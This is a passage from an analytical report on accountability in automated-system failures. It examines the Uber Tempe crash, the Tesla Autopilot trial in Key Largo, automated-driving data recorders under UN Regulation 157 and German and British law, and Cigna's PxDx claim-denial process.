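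Even the more precise log needed interpretation. According to the preliminary findings, reported by Fortune (2018) two months after the crash, the system identified Herzberg first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle, and recognised the need for emergency braking 1.3 seconds before impact. In the final report, the sequence starts with a vehicle and the emergency comes 1.2 seconds before impact. A communication delay also left the investigators unsure whether the planned slowdown had begun before Vasquez took the wheel.

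### Checking the operator's account

Vasquez told the police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere", according to the public radio report *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (NHPR, 2023). The video from the car's forward-facing cameras made the road look much darker than it was. Herzberg becomes visible in it only about two seconds before the impact, which seems to support Vasquez, but NTSB investigators who visited the site at the same time of night found that the streetlights lit Herzberg's path well enough for a driver to see her. In a police test, an officer driving the same car slowly towards the site could see a colleague in similar dark clothes, holding a bicycle, from 637 feet away. Investigators who treated the video as a record of what Vasquez could see would have wrongly excused her.

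Vasquez told the NTSB that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the tablet just before the crash. The tablet's data showed that she had not touched it for 19 minutes. Before the drive, the inward-facing camera had filmed her taking a phone from her backpack and placing it at the bottom of the centre console. Her streaming account had played a television show continuously from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., and the crash happened at 9:58.

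Together, these records make her account very hard to believe, although each one alone could have an innocent explanation. A show can play on a phone that nobody is watching, and the camera could not see the phone once it was in the console. When she glanced down, she might have been looking at the tablet just above the console. But she looked down towards the console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads, and she did so 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash.

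The NTSB also worked out whether watching the road would have helped. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before the impact, about 243 feet from where it hit Herzberg. The agency estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice her and begin to respond. That estimate seems cautious, because a car travelling at 44 miles per hour needs only about 70 feet to stop with the braking force that the police measured on that road.

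A better system would probably have prevented the death too. The Volvo came with its own automatic emergency braking, which was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its braking active. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed perfect sensors. But in a track test by the British organisation Thatcham Research, a standard car of the same model also either avoided a dummy with a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it.

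The causal model for the crash therefore resembles the one for version A of the insurance case:

*The car avoids Herzberg if the system recognises her in time or the operator watches the road.*

Neither happened, and the records support both findings equally. The system's failure does not excuse Vasquez, because Uber employed her to handle such failures. The system's output also was not misleading in the way that the summary in version B was. It gave her no sign of danger until the alert, and silence can mislead a person who has reason to rely on it. But Uber had trained her in the system's limitations, including through exercises with jaywalking pedestrians, and had instructed her to watch the road herself, so she had no good reason to take silence as a sign that the road was clear. Her conduct was blind following, provided that her circumstances allowed her to do the job.

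### From two operators to one

When Vasquez began her training in 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat behind the wheel and watched the road, while the other sat alongside and noted unusual events on a laptop. In September and October 2017, Uber gave both jobs to one person. The company told the NTSB that a new tablet had made note-taking simple enough for one person to do both jobs, and that the change allowed it to run more cars.

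The tablet simplified the notes, but the lone operator now had to look away from the road to enter them. Uber had also removed the only other person who might have spotted a pedestrian or told the operator to put her phone away. An operator with a colleague in the next seat is less likely to watch a television show. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, said in a separate statement that Uber had dropped the second person because everything was going so well. He called this automation complacency on the company's part, meaning that people monitor an automated system less carefully because it seldom fails.

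Vasquez had completed the test route 73 times in self-driving mode. The NTSB found that research consistently shows people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and it described her long distraction as a typical effect of complacency. *Autonomous driving, accidents and fatalities*, a University of York blog post, cites experts who believe that a person in this kind of monitoring role can concentrate for 10 to 30 minutes at most. The car had been on public roads for 39 minutes when it hit Herzberg.

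However, the recorded times suggest that tiredness from monitoring was not the main problem. The show started at 9:16 p.m., about three minutes before the car reached a public road, so Vasquez did not start the trip attentive and then lose concentration. Months of uneventful driving may have gradually made her complacent enough to think she could get away with it, but she also knew that Uber prohibited phone use. A more realistic job might have kept a conscientious operator alert, but it is less clear that it would have stopped someone who had planned to watch television, unless a colleague or supervisor was also monitoring her.

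### Camera footage that nobody reviewed

Uber had the means to discover this behaviour before the fatal crash. The inward-facing camera recorded Vasquez looking down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road about 23 minutes earlier. Investigators found no evidence that anyone at Uber had reviewed video of her driving before the crash, and the company had given her a performance award in the last quarter of 2017.

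Managers said they made random spot checks of such footage but conceded that the checks were infrequent and usually followed a report of a possible violation. Nobody could establish how often the checks took place, because Uber recorded only those that found something wrong. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules. Without the total number of checks, it is impossible to tell whether violations were rare or nearly universal among the operators checked. Either way, Uber knew that the problem existed. It dismissed nine of the 18 and retrained the other nine, although its disciplinary policy called for dismissing anyone who used a phone while operating a car.

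Uber regularly reviewed video from the 11 cameras its driving system used to monitor the surroundings, because its engineers needed it to improve the software. The footage of the operators had no comparable use in the company's daily work. A record that staff check only after a complaint may help explain an accident but does little to prevent one.

After the crash, Uber returned to two people per car and installed a new camera system. When the driver looks away for several seconds, the system sounds a chime and sends a report to a supervisor, who examines the video. The old camera had already captured the relevant behaviour, but the new system warns the driver while there is still time to act and makes someone responsible for checking the footage.

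### Probable cause and criminal charges

Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver* (2019) reports that the NTSB's three members voted unanimously on the probable cause, which was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. They also listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to a poor safety culture. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated-vehicle testing.

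Visual Expert, a website on human factors in accidents, objects that this ranking contradicts the agency's own premises. If people are predictably bad at monitoring automation, it is odd to call the operator's inattention the cause and the arrangement that relied on her attention only a contributing factor. The objection has some force, because nothing in the causal model makes the operator's failure more fundamental than the company's. But the website goes too far in claiming that the NTSB ignored the contributing factors. Most of the agency's findings concern Uber and its regulators, and the recommendations address only them.

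The criminal law treated the two parties much less evenly. Arizona prosecutors said in March 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, according to Insurance Journal. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, which carries a minimum of one year in prison, according to the Phoenix television station ABC15. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Under the plea agreement, the offence would become a misdemeanour if she met her probation conditions. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury weighed her neglect against Uber's decisions.

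### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) opens with the Tempe crash as an example of a wider problem. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the operator of an automated system absorbs the blame for an accident they had limited control over, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish posted a first version of the paper in April 2016, so the concept predates the crash.

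One of her main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and the reading the operators used instead was wrong. Much like the reviewer in version B, they made a bad decision based on wrong information.

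Vasquez's situation in the last seconds was different, because she could have seen Herzberg through the windscreen without the system's help and taken control simply by braking or steering. She was rightly blamed for not watching the road, and an account that treats her only as a scapegoat leaves out the television show.

Elish's argument fits better when it covers the months before the crash. Vasquez did not decide to remove the second operator, switch off Volvo's braking or delay the emergency response, and she had no part in the failure to review the footage. MIT Technology Review notes that early headlines focused on Uber, but attention shifted to the driver within days. She was the only person prosecutors charged, so the criminal case held nobody to account for the decisions that made her the last safeguard. This does not prove that the charge was unjust, since a company's poor safety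 culture is not necessarily a crime.

The NTSB report is evidence that blame need not collect in this way, because it exposed Uber's neglect as well as Vasquez's. But the evidence against her was much easier to gather. A camera had filmed her for the whole trip, whereas Uber could not document how often its managers had looked at the footage.

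## The Tesla Autopilot trial and recorders that show who was driving

After the Tempe crash, Uber gave federal investigators its driving system's log. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a lawsuit over another fatal crash, Tesla said for years that it did not have the most detailed record of what its car had detected. The victims' side eventually recovered a copy from the car's computer, and Tesla turned out to have had the data on its own servers since the night of the crash.

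### The crash in Key Largo

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S after dark on Card Sound Road in Key Largo, Florida, a few miles from his home. The two-lane road is mostly unlit and ends at a T-junction. McGee had switched on Autopilot, which combines a cruise control that adapts to traffic with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. The cruise control limited the car to 45 miles per hour on this kind of road. McGee overrode the limit by pressing the accelerator and drove at 62, but Autosteer stayed on.

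McGee then dropped his phone and reached down to pick it up. The car ran a stop sign, crossed the junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured. McGee settled with Angulo and Benavides Leon's family, who also sued Tesla.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), which decided which claims could go to trial, sets out the facts both sides agreed on. Autopilot is a Level 2 system under the Society of Automotive Engineers' classification, so the driver must watch the road at all times and remains responsible for the car. McGee admitted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, which gave him about 11 seconds at 62 miles per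 hour.

McGee was therefore overseeing an automated system, as Rafaela Vasquez had been in Tempe. But he was a customer, not an employee, and nobody had trained him for the role.

### The missing crash data

When a Tesla crashes, its computer packs the relevant data into a single file, which Tesla calls a snapshot, and sends it to the company. Tesla can use the file to make an augmented video of what the car detected and what it was about to do. *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, describes this process and the long search for the snapshot from McGee's crash.

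The car uploaded the snapshot within about three minutes of the crash, according to Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame*, which is based on the trial transcripts. Tesla's server confirmed receipt, and the car marked its own copy for deletion. Thadani and Siddiqui's Washington Post report, *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, describes this as standard practice for Teslas. A file marked for deletion usually stays on the chip until the computer overwrites it, so a specialist could still recover the data. Without a specialist, the only accessible copy was Tesla's.

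In May 2019 Corporal David Riso of the Florida Highway Patrol asked Tesla for data. He testified that a Tesla lawyer told him he did not need a subpoena and dictated what to request in a letter. Electrek reports that Riso received call logs and a copy of the owner's manual, but not the snapshot. In June he took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him the data was corrupted. The technician later stated that he had never powered on the Autopilot computer, but Tesla withdrew his account after finding evidence that contradicted it. Powering on the computer could have let it install updates over the deleted file.

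The plaintiffs' lawyers began asking Tesla for the crash data in May 2023. Tesla found video from the forward-facing camera and some diagnostic data, and concluded that the car had never sent a snapshot. In August 2024 the lawyers obtained the two computers from the Highway Patrol, which still had them after five years. Tesla suggested powering on the Autopilot computer to see what it held. A hacker known online as greentheonly, who was advising the plaintiffs, objected strongly, and the two sides agreed on terms for him to examine the data. Working from an exact copy of the computer's memory, he found the deleted data within minutes, and confirmation that Tesla had received it.

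Tesla says that it made an honest mistake. It normally lists each snapshot under one identifier for the car's computer and another for the trip. Its staff searched for both, found neither and told the plaintiffs and the court that they had no further data. Joel Smith, a lawyer for Tesla, told the Washington Post that the company had been "clumsy" but had done nothing improper. He told the jury that Tesla would never have thought of hiding the data, because the data helped its defence.

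The plaintiffs accused Tesla of deliberate concealment. A manager on the Autopilot team testified that someone at the company had probably acted to delete the copy in its central database. That might explain why the search failed, but it does not establish who did it or why. In April 2025 Judge Beth Bloom found that Tesla had been negligent, but she was not persuaded that it had wilfully withheld the data or tried to destroy it. She therefore refused to punish Tesla by declaring the car defective, and instead ordered it to pay what the plaintiffs had spent on recovering and testing the data. Electrek's headline accuses Tesla of lying, which goes further than her finding.

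An honest mistake by Tesla would have hurt the plaintiffs as much as a cover-up. They were preparing to go to trial without the snapshot, and they could disprove Tesla's statement only because the police had kept the computer and nobody had overwritten the file. The most useful evidence for this was a small confirmation from the server, stored in the car. It proved that Tesla had received a snapshot, even before anyone had reconstructed the contents. A deployer that worries about a provider's logs could easily ask for such receipts and keep them where the provider cannot delete them. Recovering the contents may become harder, since greentheonly says that Tesla has tightened access to crash data and that he could not extract it from a car today.

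### What the car had detected

According to the agreed facts, before the crash the car detected a stop sign, the line painted at the junction, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the parked Tahoe. It sounded no alarm and did not brake.

In the video that the plaintiffs made from the snapshot, the car detects a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away. At 62 miles per hour, that is 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before impact. The planned path runs straight through the Tahoe. The plaintiffs also said that radar data, which Tesla handed over late, showed the stationary Tahoe from more than 350 feet away, nearly four seconds before impact.

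Each side used the video to support its case. Brett Schreiber, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, emphasised that the car had failed to warn McGee that the road was ending. Smith told the jury that McGee would have had plenty of time to react if he had been watching. The detection distances barely support Smith's argument, because an ordinary driver needs much of 1.9 seconds to start braking. The 1,000 feet of clear view are much better evidence of what McGee could have done. But 170 feet might have been enough for an automatic brake. A car braking hard on a dry road stops from that speed in roughly 160 to 185 feet, so it would have stopped just short of the Tahoe or hit it slowly.

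The last messages to McGee are less clear. About 66 seconds before the crash, the car displayed a notice that the cruise control would not brake while he was pressing the accelerator. One passage in the order states that he received no other alert before the impact, but another states that Autopilot switched itself off about 1.65 seconds before impact, with a visual alert and no recorded reason. Perhaps the first passage refers only to warnings that might have helped him. McGee was looking at the floor and was very unlikely to have seen a visual alert, but investigators should not have to guess what the software showed the person using it.

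### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025, after a three-week trial, the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* reports that Tesla has to pay about $243 million: $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. The first two sums are Tesla's third of the compensation. The jury did not reduce the punitive damages for McGee's share because they are meant to punish Tesla.

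The split of blame would have mattered even more if McGee had sued, because a driver with two thirds of the blame would receive nothing in most American states, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*. Benavides Leon and Angulo, however, were bystanders.

Tesla (2025) asked Bloom to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. It argued that McGee alone had caused the crash, because he was speeding, looking for his phone and pressing the accelerator, and that no car sold anywhere in 2019 could have prevented it. According to Tesla, the plaintiffs' experts never identified a comparable 2019 car with all the features they demanded, including a driver-monitoring camera. Tesla also argued that companies that fear such verdicts may hold back new safety features. It said Florida law caps punitive damages at three times the compensation.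 By its figures, the cap would cut the punitive damages from $200 million to about $127 million.

In the motion, Tesla also called the evidence about the missing data a prejudicial "sideshow". The objection has some merit, because how Tesla searched its servers in 2023 has no bearing on whether it designed a car badly in 2019, and Bloom had already found no bad faith. The jurors gave no reasons, so nobody can tell whether the 33 per cent reflects the car's design alone or also their annoyance about the missing data. If Tesla had found the snapshot in 2019, it could have tried the case without that evidence.

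Bloom rejected the motion in a decision made public in February 2026. She wrote that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments (The Daily Record, *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash*, 2026). Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups support Tesla and fear for the development of innovative products (Kang, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*, 2026). The plaintiffs responded in September that the jury had heard enough to conclude that Autopilot was defective and that McGee had been misled about its safety (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). In the latest report, dated 9 November 2026, Tesla was still urging the court to throw out the verdict, arguing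 that the collision was caused by the driver's recklessness and not by a defect in the car (Curley, 2026).

### Three questions about one crash

The trial combined three questions that call for different evidence.

| Question | What the car's data showed | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| What did the driver do? | His speed, his use of the accelerator and his failure to brake | Where he was looking, and why |
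| What did the system do? | What it detected, which path it planned and when it switched off | Whether a well-designed system would have braked |
| What had the driver been led to believe? | Which warnings the car had given him | What he had seen, heard and understood about Autopilot |

The most important facts about McGee's conduct came from McGee himself, who told the emergency operator within minutes that he had dropped his phone and had not been looking. The snapshot could not have revealed this, because Tesla judged attention by whether the driver's hands were on the wheel. Schreiber said the data showed McGee's hands off the wheel, but Tesla said in its motion that he was holding it with one hand and searching for the phone with the other. In Tempe, by contrast, a camera had filmed Vasquez for the whole trip.

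The data was most useful for the second question. It showed that the car had detected the Tahoe and the pedestrian, so a lack of detection did not cause the failure to brake. Electrek also reports that, according to Alan Moore, an engineer who testified for the plaintiffs, the recovered data showed that the map in the car's computer marked the area as restricted for Autosteer, but Autopilot neither switched off nor issued a warning. The owner's manual states that Autosteer is intended only for highways and limited-access roads.

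But the parties still disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had disabled the automatic emergency brake, and about what the car should have done. Tesla argued that no car of the time braked for objects outside its lane, and Moore had never firmly concluded that the emergency brake should have triggered. To decide what the car should have done, the jury had to compare it with other possible designs, and a log of one drive is of little use for that comparison.

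The evidence on the third question is mixed. McGee testified that he expected Autopilot to keep the car in its lane and to stop for a parked car. He thought he had got this impression from information about the car and from videos, one of which showed people driving Teslas without using their hands. Tesla had published a video claiming that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons", but there is no evidence that McGee saw it.

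But he also testified that he had known the car was not self-driving, that it would not stop at stop signs and that watching for them was his job. In his recorded remarks after the crash, he mentioned the phone and "cruise control", but not a belief that the car would stop by itself. He may have held that belief and not thought to tell the police, but he described it in detail only in a lawsuit, where both sides had an interest in what he said.

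The car's warning history further complicates the case. If a driver ignores too many warnings to pay attention, Autopilot becomes unavailable, which the plaintiffs' experts called a "strikeout". McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months of owning the car. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and continued with Autopilot on. On his last drive he already had one strikeout and was one chime away from a second.

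This history makes it hard to believe he thought he didn't need to pay attention to the car. But he also learned from it that he could ignore the warnings and only have to stop briefly. Tesla had recorded his misuse but neither trained him nor significantly restricted his use of Autopilot. Uber similarly left its camera footage unwatched, but Tesla's records were easier to act on because the car had already counted the violations.

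The verdict does not establish what McGee believed. Stempel (2025) reports that Bloom dismissed the negligent misrepresentation claim before the trial but allowed the failure-to-warn claim, partly because drivers might find it hard to find Autopilot's risks in the touchscreen manual. The jury could therefore hold Tesla liable for poor design or inadequate warnings without finding that any particular statement had deceived McGee.

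### The recorder in UN Regulation 157

Drivers using Autopilot are supposed to watch the road at all times. More automated systems let the driver look away for part of the journey and then alert the driver to take over, so after a crash the driver and the manufacturer may each claim that the other was in charge. To help settle such disputes, UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, requires a recorder called the *data storage system for automated driving*. The regulation covers cars that keep themselves in a lane on motorways and similar roads. The United States does not apply it, and it would not cover a Level 2 system such as Autopilot anyway.

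The recorder must make an entry whenever one of these events occurs:

- the driver activates the system, or deactivates it with a button, the steering wheel, the brake or the accelerator
- the system demands that the driver take over, for instance because of a fault or because the driver seems unavailable
- the system weakens or suppresses the driver's input
- an emergency manoeuvre starts or ends
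- the system begins to bring the car to a safe stop because nobody has taken over
- the car detects a collision, or triggers its separate crash recorder
- the system or the vehicle has a severe failure.

Each entry contains the type of event, the reason for it if there is one, the date, and the time, recorded to the second and accurate to within one second. It must also let investigators identify the software version. If several events share a timestamp, the record must preserve their order.

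A resolution of one second is coarse for a crash. In Key Largo, Autopilot switched off 1.65 seconds before the impact, and in Tempe the operator turned the wheel less than 0.2 seconds after the alert. The recorder could show the order of such events, but not whether a person had time to react. It is still precise enough for its main purpose, because a driver who does not respond to a demand to take over normally has at least ten seconds before the system starts its safe stop. If the recorder shows a demand at 14:02:10 and a collision at 14:02:13, the manufacturer can't plausibly claim that the driver ignored the demand for half a minute.

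When the memory is full, new entries replace the oldest ones, subject to national rules on how long the data must remain available. The data must survive a serious crash, and the manufacturer must protect it against manipulation. Investigators must be able to read it through a standard interface in the car, using instructions from the manufacturer. With such a recorder, the plaintiffs in Florida could have learned whether Autopilot was on without a hacker, but they would still have needed one to recover the snapshot, because the recorder doesn't store images or a list of detected objects.

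### Storage and legal roles in Germany and Britain

The regulation leaves national law to decide who can see the data. Since 2017, section 63a of Germany's Road Traffic Act has required cars with highly or fully automated driving functions to store the time and satellite position when control passes between driver and system, when the system asks the driver to take over, and when the system has a technical fault. Authorities that punish traffic offences can demand the data. After an accident, the vehicle's keeper must also arrange for others to receive the data if they need it to pursue or defend a legal claim, so a victim can ask someone other than the manufacturer for it.

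German law also limits how long the data may be stored, mainly to protect the driver's privacy. The limit is normally six months, or three years if the car was in an accident. If this law had applied to the Key Largo crash, the three-year limit would have expired in April 2022. Benavides Leon's estate sued Tesla a year before that date, but the lawyers did not start requesting crash data until a year after it. Victims therefore need to learn about the recorder soon after an accident, while they can still use their legal right to its data.

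The same Act lets the driver turn away from the traffic while the system drives, but she must take over without delay when it prompts her to, or when obvious circumstances show that it can no longer drive properly. The recorder can prove that the system issued a prompt, but proving that the circumstances were obvious requires other evidence about the road, the weather and what she could notice while doing something else.

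Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns the duties to named roles. An *authorised self-driving entity*, usually the manufacturer or software developer, answers to the regulator for how the vehicle drives itself. A *user-in-charge* is a person in the vehicle who is able to take control. While the system is driving, she is generally immune from prosecution for offences arising from how it drives, such as speeding. She must take over when the system properly prompts her to, and she remains responsible for matters such as insurance. If a vehicle can complete a journey without a user-in-charge, a licensed operator oversees it instead. The government says it aims to have the full system working in the second half of 2027.

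To count as self-driving under the Act, a vehicle must travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it in order to step in. Autopilot depends on that monitoring, so a driver in McGee's position would get no immunity. The Act would thus avoid one kind of muddle that the Key Largo trial exposed, in which a person is fully responsible for a car that seems to do most of the driving. Drivers could still be confused about this, and the Act separately makes it an offence for a business to promote a vehicle in a way likely to confuse users about whether it can safely drive itself.

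The UN forum that adopted Regulation 157, which covers automated driving in motorway lanes, set June 2026 as its target for adopting broader rules on automated driving systems. Under the drafts, manufacturers would make a systematic case that a system is safe, maintain an organisation that manages its risks and report on how it performs in use. Reports from a whole fleet could reveal that many drivers misunderstand the same request to take over, which investigators would struggle to see in the record of one crash.

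### Control and belief

Suppose two people buy the same car with a Level 2 system. The first reads the manual and practises on a quiet road. A salesman tells the second that the car will stop for anything in its way. Both later look down at a phone on the same road and hit a parked vehicle. A recorder like the one in Regulation 157 would produce identical entries for the two drives, showing an active system, no demand to take over and a collision. It would not show that the first driver knowingly took the risk while the second relied on what the salesman had told him.

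A more detailed log would not separate them either, because the difference arose before the journey began. Investigators would have to find out what the seller said, which videos and manual the buyer had seen, how the car presented its limits on the screen and what the driver said soon after the crash. Even a complete decision log would omit misleading sales claims or instructions, because they are not outputs of the AI system. The audit trail should therefore include the software version and dated copies of the training material, advertising and instructions that users received.

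Evidence about other drivers can help, but only up to a point. The US road safety regulator concluded that the name "Autopilot" may lead people to trust the system too much. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers, or 7 per cent, thought the car could drive itself. *Tesla Avoids California Sales Halt Over Autopilot Marketing* (Bloomberg Law, February 2026) reported that Tesla had stopped using the name in California, where the state had called its marketing misleading. This supports the view that Tesla's descriptions could mislead a reasonable buyer. But most drivers in the survey did not make that mistake, and Mary Cummings, an expert for the plaintiffs, conceded that she had no scientific study showing the name confused users.

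On the agreed facts, McGee followed the system blindly, whatever he had heard about the car, because he failed to make the check his role required and nothing prevented him from making it. Whether Tesla also misled him is much less certain, because his own testimony supports both answers. If investigators asked only who was in control, they would never consider whether the manufacturer had misled the driver. They would find the driver responsible in every Level 2 crash, even if the manufacturer had overstated what its system could do.

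## Cigna's claim denials and the time spent on each review

The investigators in Tempe and Key Largo each reconstructed a single drive, but the main evidence in the dispute over the American health insurer Cigna is an average over hundreds of thousands of decisions. In March 2023 the non-profit news organisation ProPublica published *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, an investigation with The Capitol Forum that drew on internal documents and interviews with former Cigna staff. According to the documents, Cigna's doctors refused over 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

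### How PxDx works

The doctors used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". It deals with bills for treatment that the patient has already received:

1. Cigna keeps a list of tests and procedures, and for each one the diagnoses that make it medically necessary in Cigna's view.
2. The patient's doctor sends a bill with codes for the procedure and the diagnosis.
3. Software compares the codes with the list. If they match, Cigna pays automatically.
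4. If they don't match, the software passes the claim to a medical director, a doctor whom Cigna employs to review claims.
5. The medical director signs the denial electronically, usually in a batch with many others, and Cigna sends the patient a letter.

Former employees told ProPublica that the medical directors saw no patient records. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor said, adding that 50 claims took ten seconds.

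The system makes economic sense. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who developed it, said that Cigna used to pay many cheap claims because reviewing them cost more than the treatment. A conventional denial, which involved a nurse and a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list. It was then paying for every such test without looking at the file, so PxDx would not replace careful reading by doctors. Cigna expected PxDx to refuse about 17,800 claims a year and save roughly $2.4 million, or $135 per claim. Having doctors read each file could easily have cost more than that.

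### What the average can establish

At an average of 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours, shared among all the doctors over two months. Individual review times may have varied widely, but if a proper review takes at least *t* seconds, the share of claims that received one cannot exceed 1.2/*t*. Otherwise, those reviews alone would have taken more than the total recorded time.

| If a proper review takes at least | Largest possible share that received one | Out of 300,000 claims |
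|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 12% | 36,000 |
| 1 minute | 2% | 6,000 |
| 5 minutes | 0.4% | 1,200 |

Nobody can read a medical file in ten seconds, so if the average is right, doctors did not normally read individual files.

The number of denials supports the same conclusion without relying on Cigna's timing. One medical director, Cheryl Dopke, rejected 121,000 claims in January and February 2022, according to an internal spreadsheet. If she had spent eight hours reviewing claims on each of the 41 weekdays in those months, she would have had less than ten seconds per claim. Even if reviews took eight times as long as the recorded average, she could not have read the files.

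It is harder to tell what the doctors did instead. At an average of 1.2 seconds per claim, a batch of 50 takes one minute. A doctor might spend that minute scanning the whole list, or study one odd claim and sign the other 49 unread. If all 50 are bills for the same test with the same unlisted diagnosis, a single decision may reasonably cover them all. ProPublica also did not explain when the timing of each review began and ended. If a doctor read the list before the software began timing her, the average understates the time she spent.

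More time on each review would not necessarily have led to better decisions. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, had a $350 blood test in 2021 that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Dopke signed the PxDx denial. When van Terheyden appealed, another Cigna doctor, who evidently considered more information than Dopke had, again refused payment because his records contained no earlier evidence of a deficiency, although the test was meant to find one. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer judged it necessary, and Cigna paid.

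The finding that doctors did not read the files does not establish who was at fault. Many states require an insurer's doctors to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds, but Cigna's process let them do this without reading the file, and Cigna sent them a monthly scorecard of how fast they cleared PxDx cases. The time spent on each review is therefore better evidence against Cigna's process than against any one doctor.

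### Cigna's account of the system

Cigna (2023) described PxDx as software, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm", that matches codes under its published coverage policies. It is hard to accept that PxDx is not an algorithm in the ordinary sense, since it follows a fixed procedure for comparing codes with a list. But nothing in ProPublica's description suggests machine learning. The difference matters to investigators because they can read a list and see which diagnosis is missing, whereas a language model's omission may be difficult to reproduce.

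Cigna states on an undated fact page that it uses PxDx for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, such as chemical peels and vitamin D tests, and that the software automatically pays 94 per cent of the claims it checks. Denials through PxDx make up less than 1 per cent of all Cigna's claims. Doctors can resubmit a denied claim with a different diagnosis code, and most patients pay nothing extra because providers in Cigna's network should not bill them for it.

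These percentages are compatible with ProPublica's count. For 300,000 denials to be less than 1 per cent, Cigna must have handled more than 30 million claims in the two months, which is plausible for a company whose plans cover 18 million people. By these figures, Cigna refused only a minority of the claims that PxDx examined. However, the 94 per cent describes the software's work, and the dispute is about the claims that the software passed to the doctors.

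After the investigation appeared, Cigna sent ProPublica four examples of what it considered errors and omissions, none of which concerned the 1.2-second figure. Two years later, in a joint court filing, the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna called the figure inaccurate but offered no other. It said its medical directors looked at the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial.

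A doctor who knows the policies well can compare two codes quickly, so the review times are weaker evidence against a claim that she compared the codes than against a claim that she read the file. But if she only repeats the software's comparison, she can catch little beyond software errors. She will miss a patient who needed the test for a reason that the codes leave out.

### Kisting-Leung v. Cigna

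Suzanne Kisting-Leung and other patients sued Cigna in July 2023. *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) decided which of their claims could continue. A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss must generally assume that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the order does not confirm the 1.2-second figure.

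The patients' health plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors used the system. Judge Dale Drozd disagreed, reading the plans' plain language to mean that an algorithm may not make the decision even if a medical director "pushes the button". He also considered a California law that reserves denials based on medical necessity for licensed health professionals, and wrote that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly cannot even oversee the algorithm. He therefore treated review time as relevant to whether a human had made the decision.

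Drozd found that PxDx had not handled the claims of three of the six plaintiffs, relying on a declaration by a Cigna medical officer. The officer said that every PxDx denial produces separate letters to the patient and the provider, and that no such letters existed for these three plaintiffs. They had no evidence to the contrary. Cigna both provided the assurance that PxDx always produces letters and held the files.

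Another plaintiff, Randall Rentsch, alleged in his complaint that Cigna had told him in a 2016 letter that PxDx had reviewed his claim. Drozd dismissed two of Rentsch's three legal claims as too late, partly because of this allegation. Five weeks later, Cigna (2025) denied having sent the letter but admitted that it had refused to pay for some of his drug tests after a PxDx review in 2016.

Drozd also dismissed the plaintiffs' claim for unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. He let some plaintiffs continue with claims that Cigna had breached its duty to run the plans in their members' interest and that it had competed unfairly under California law.

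According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed in August, two named plaintiffs remain and Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The parties proposed that the plaintiffs ask the court on 29 October 2026 to let them represent other patients in a class action. The trial was then scheduled for November 2027. The documents may settle how Cigna measured the 1.2 seconds, but the public may not see them soon, because in September 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California approved an order protecting confidential material.

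### The suits over nH Predict

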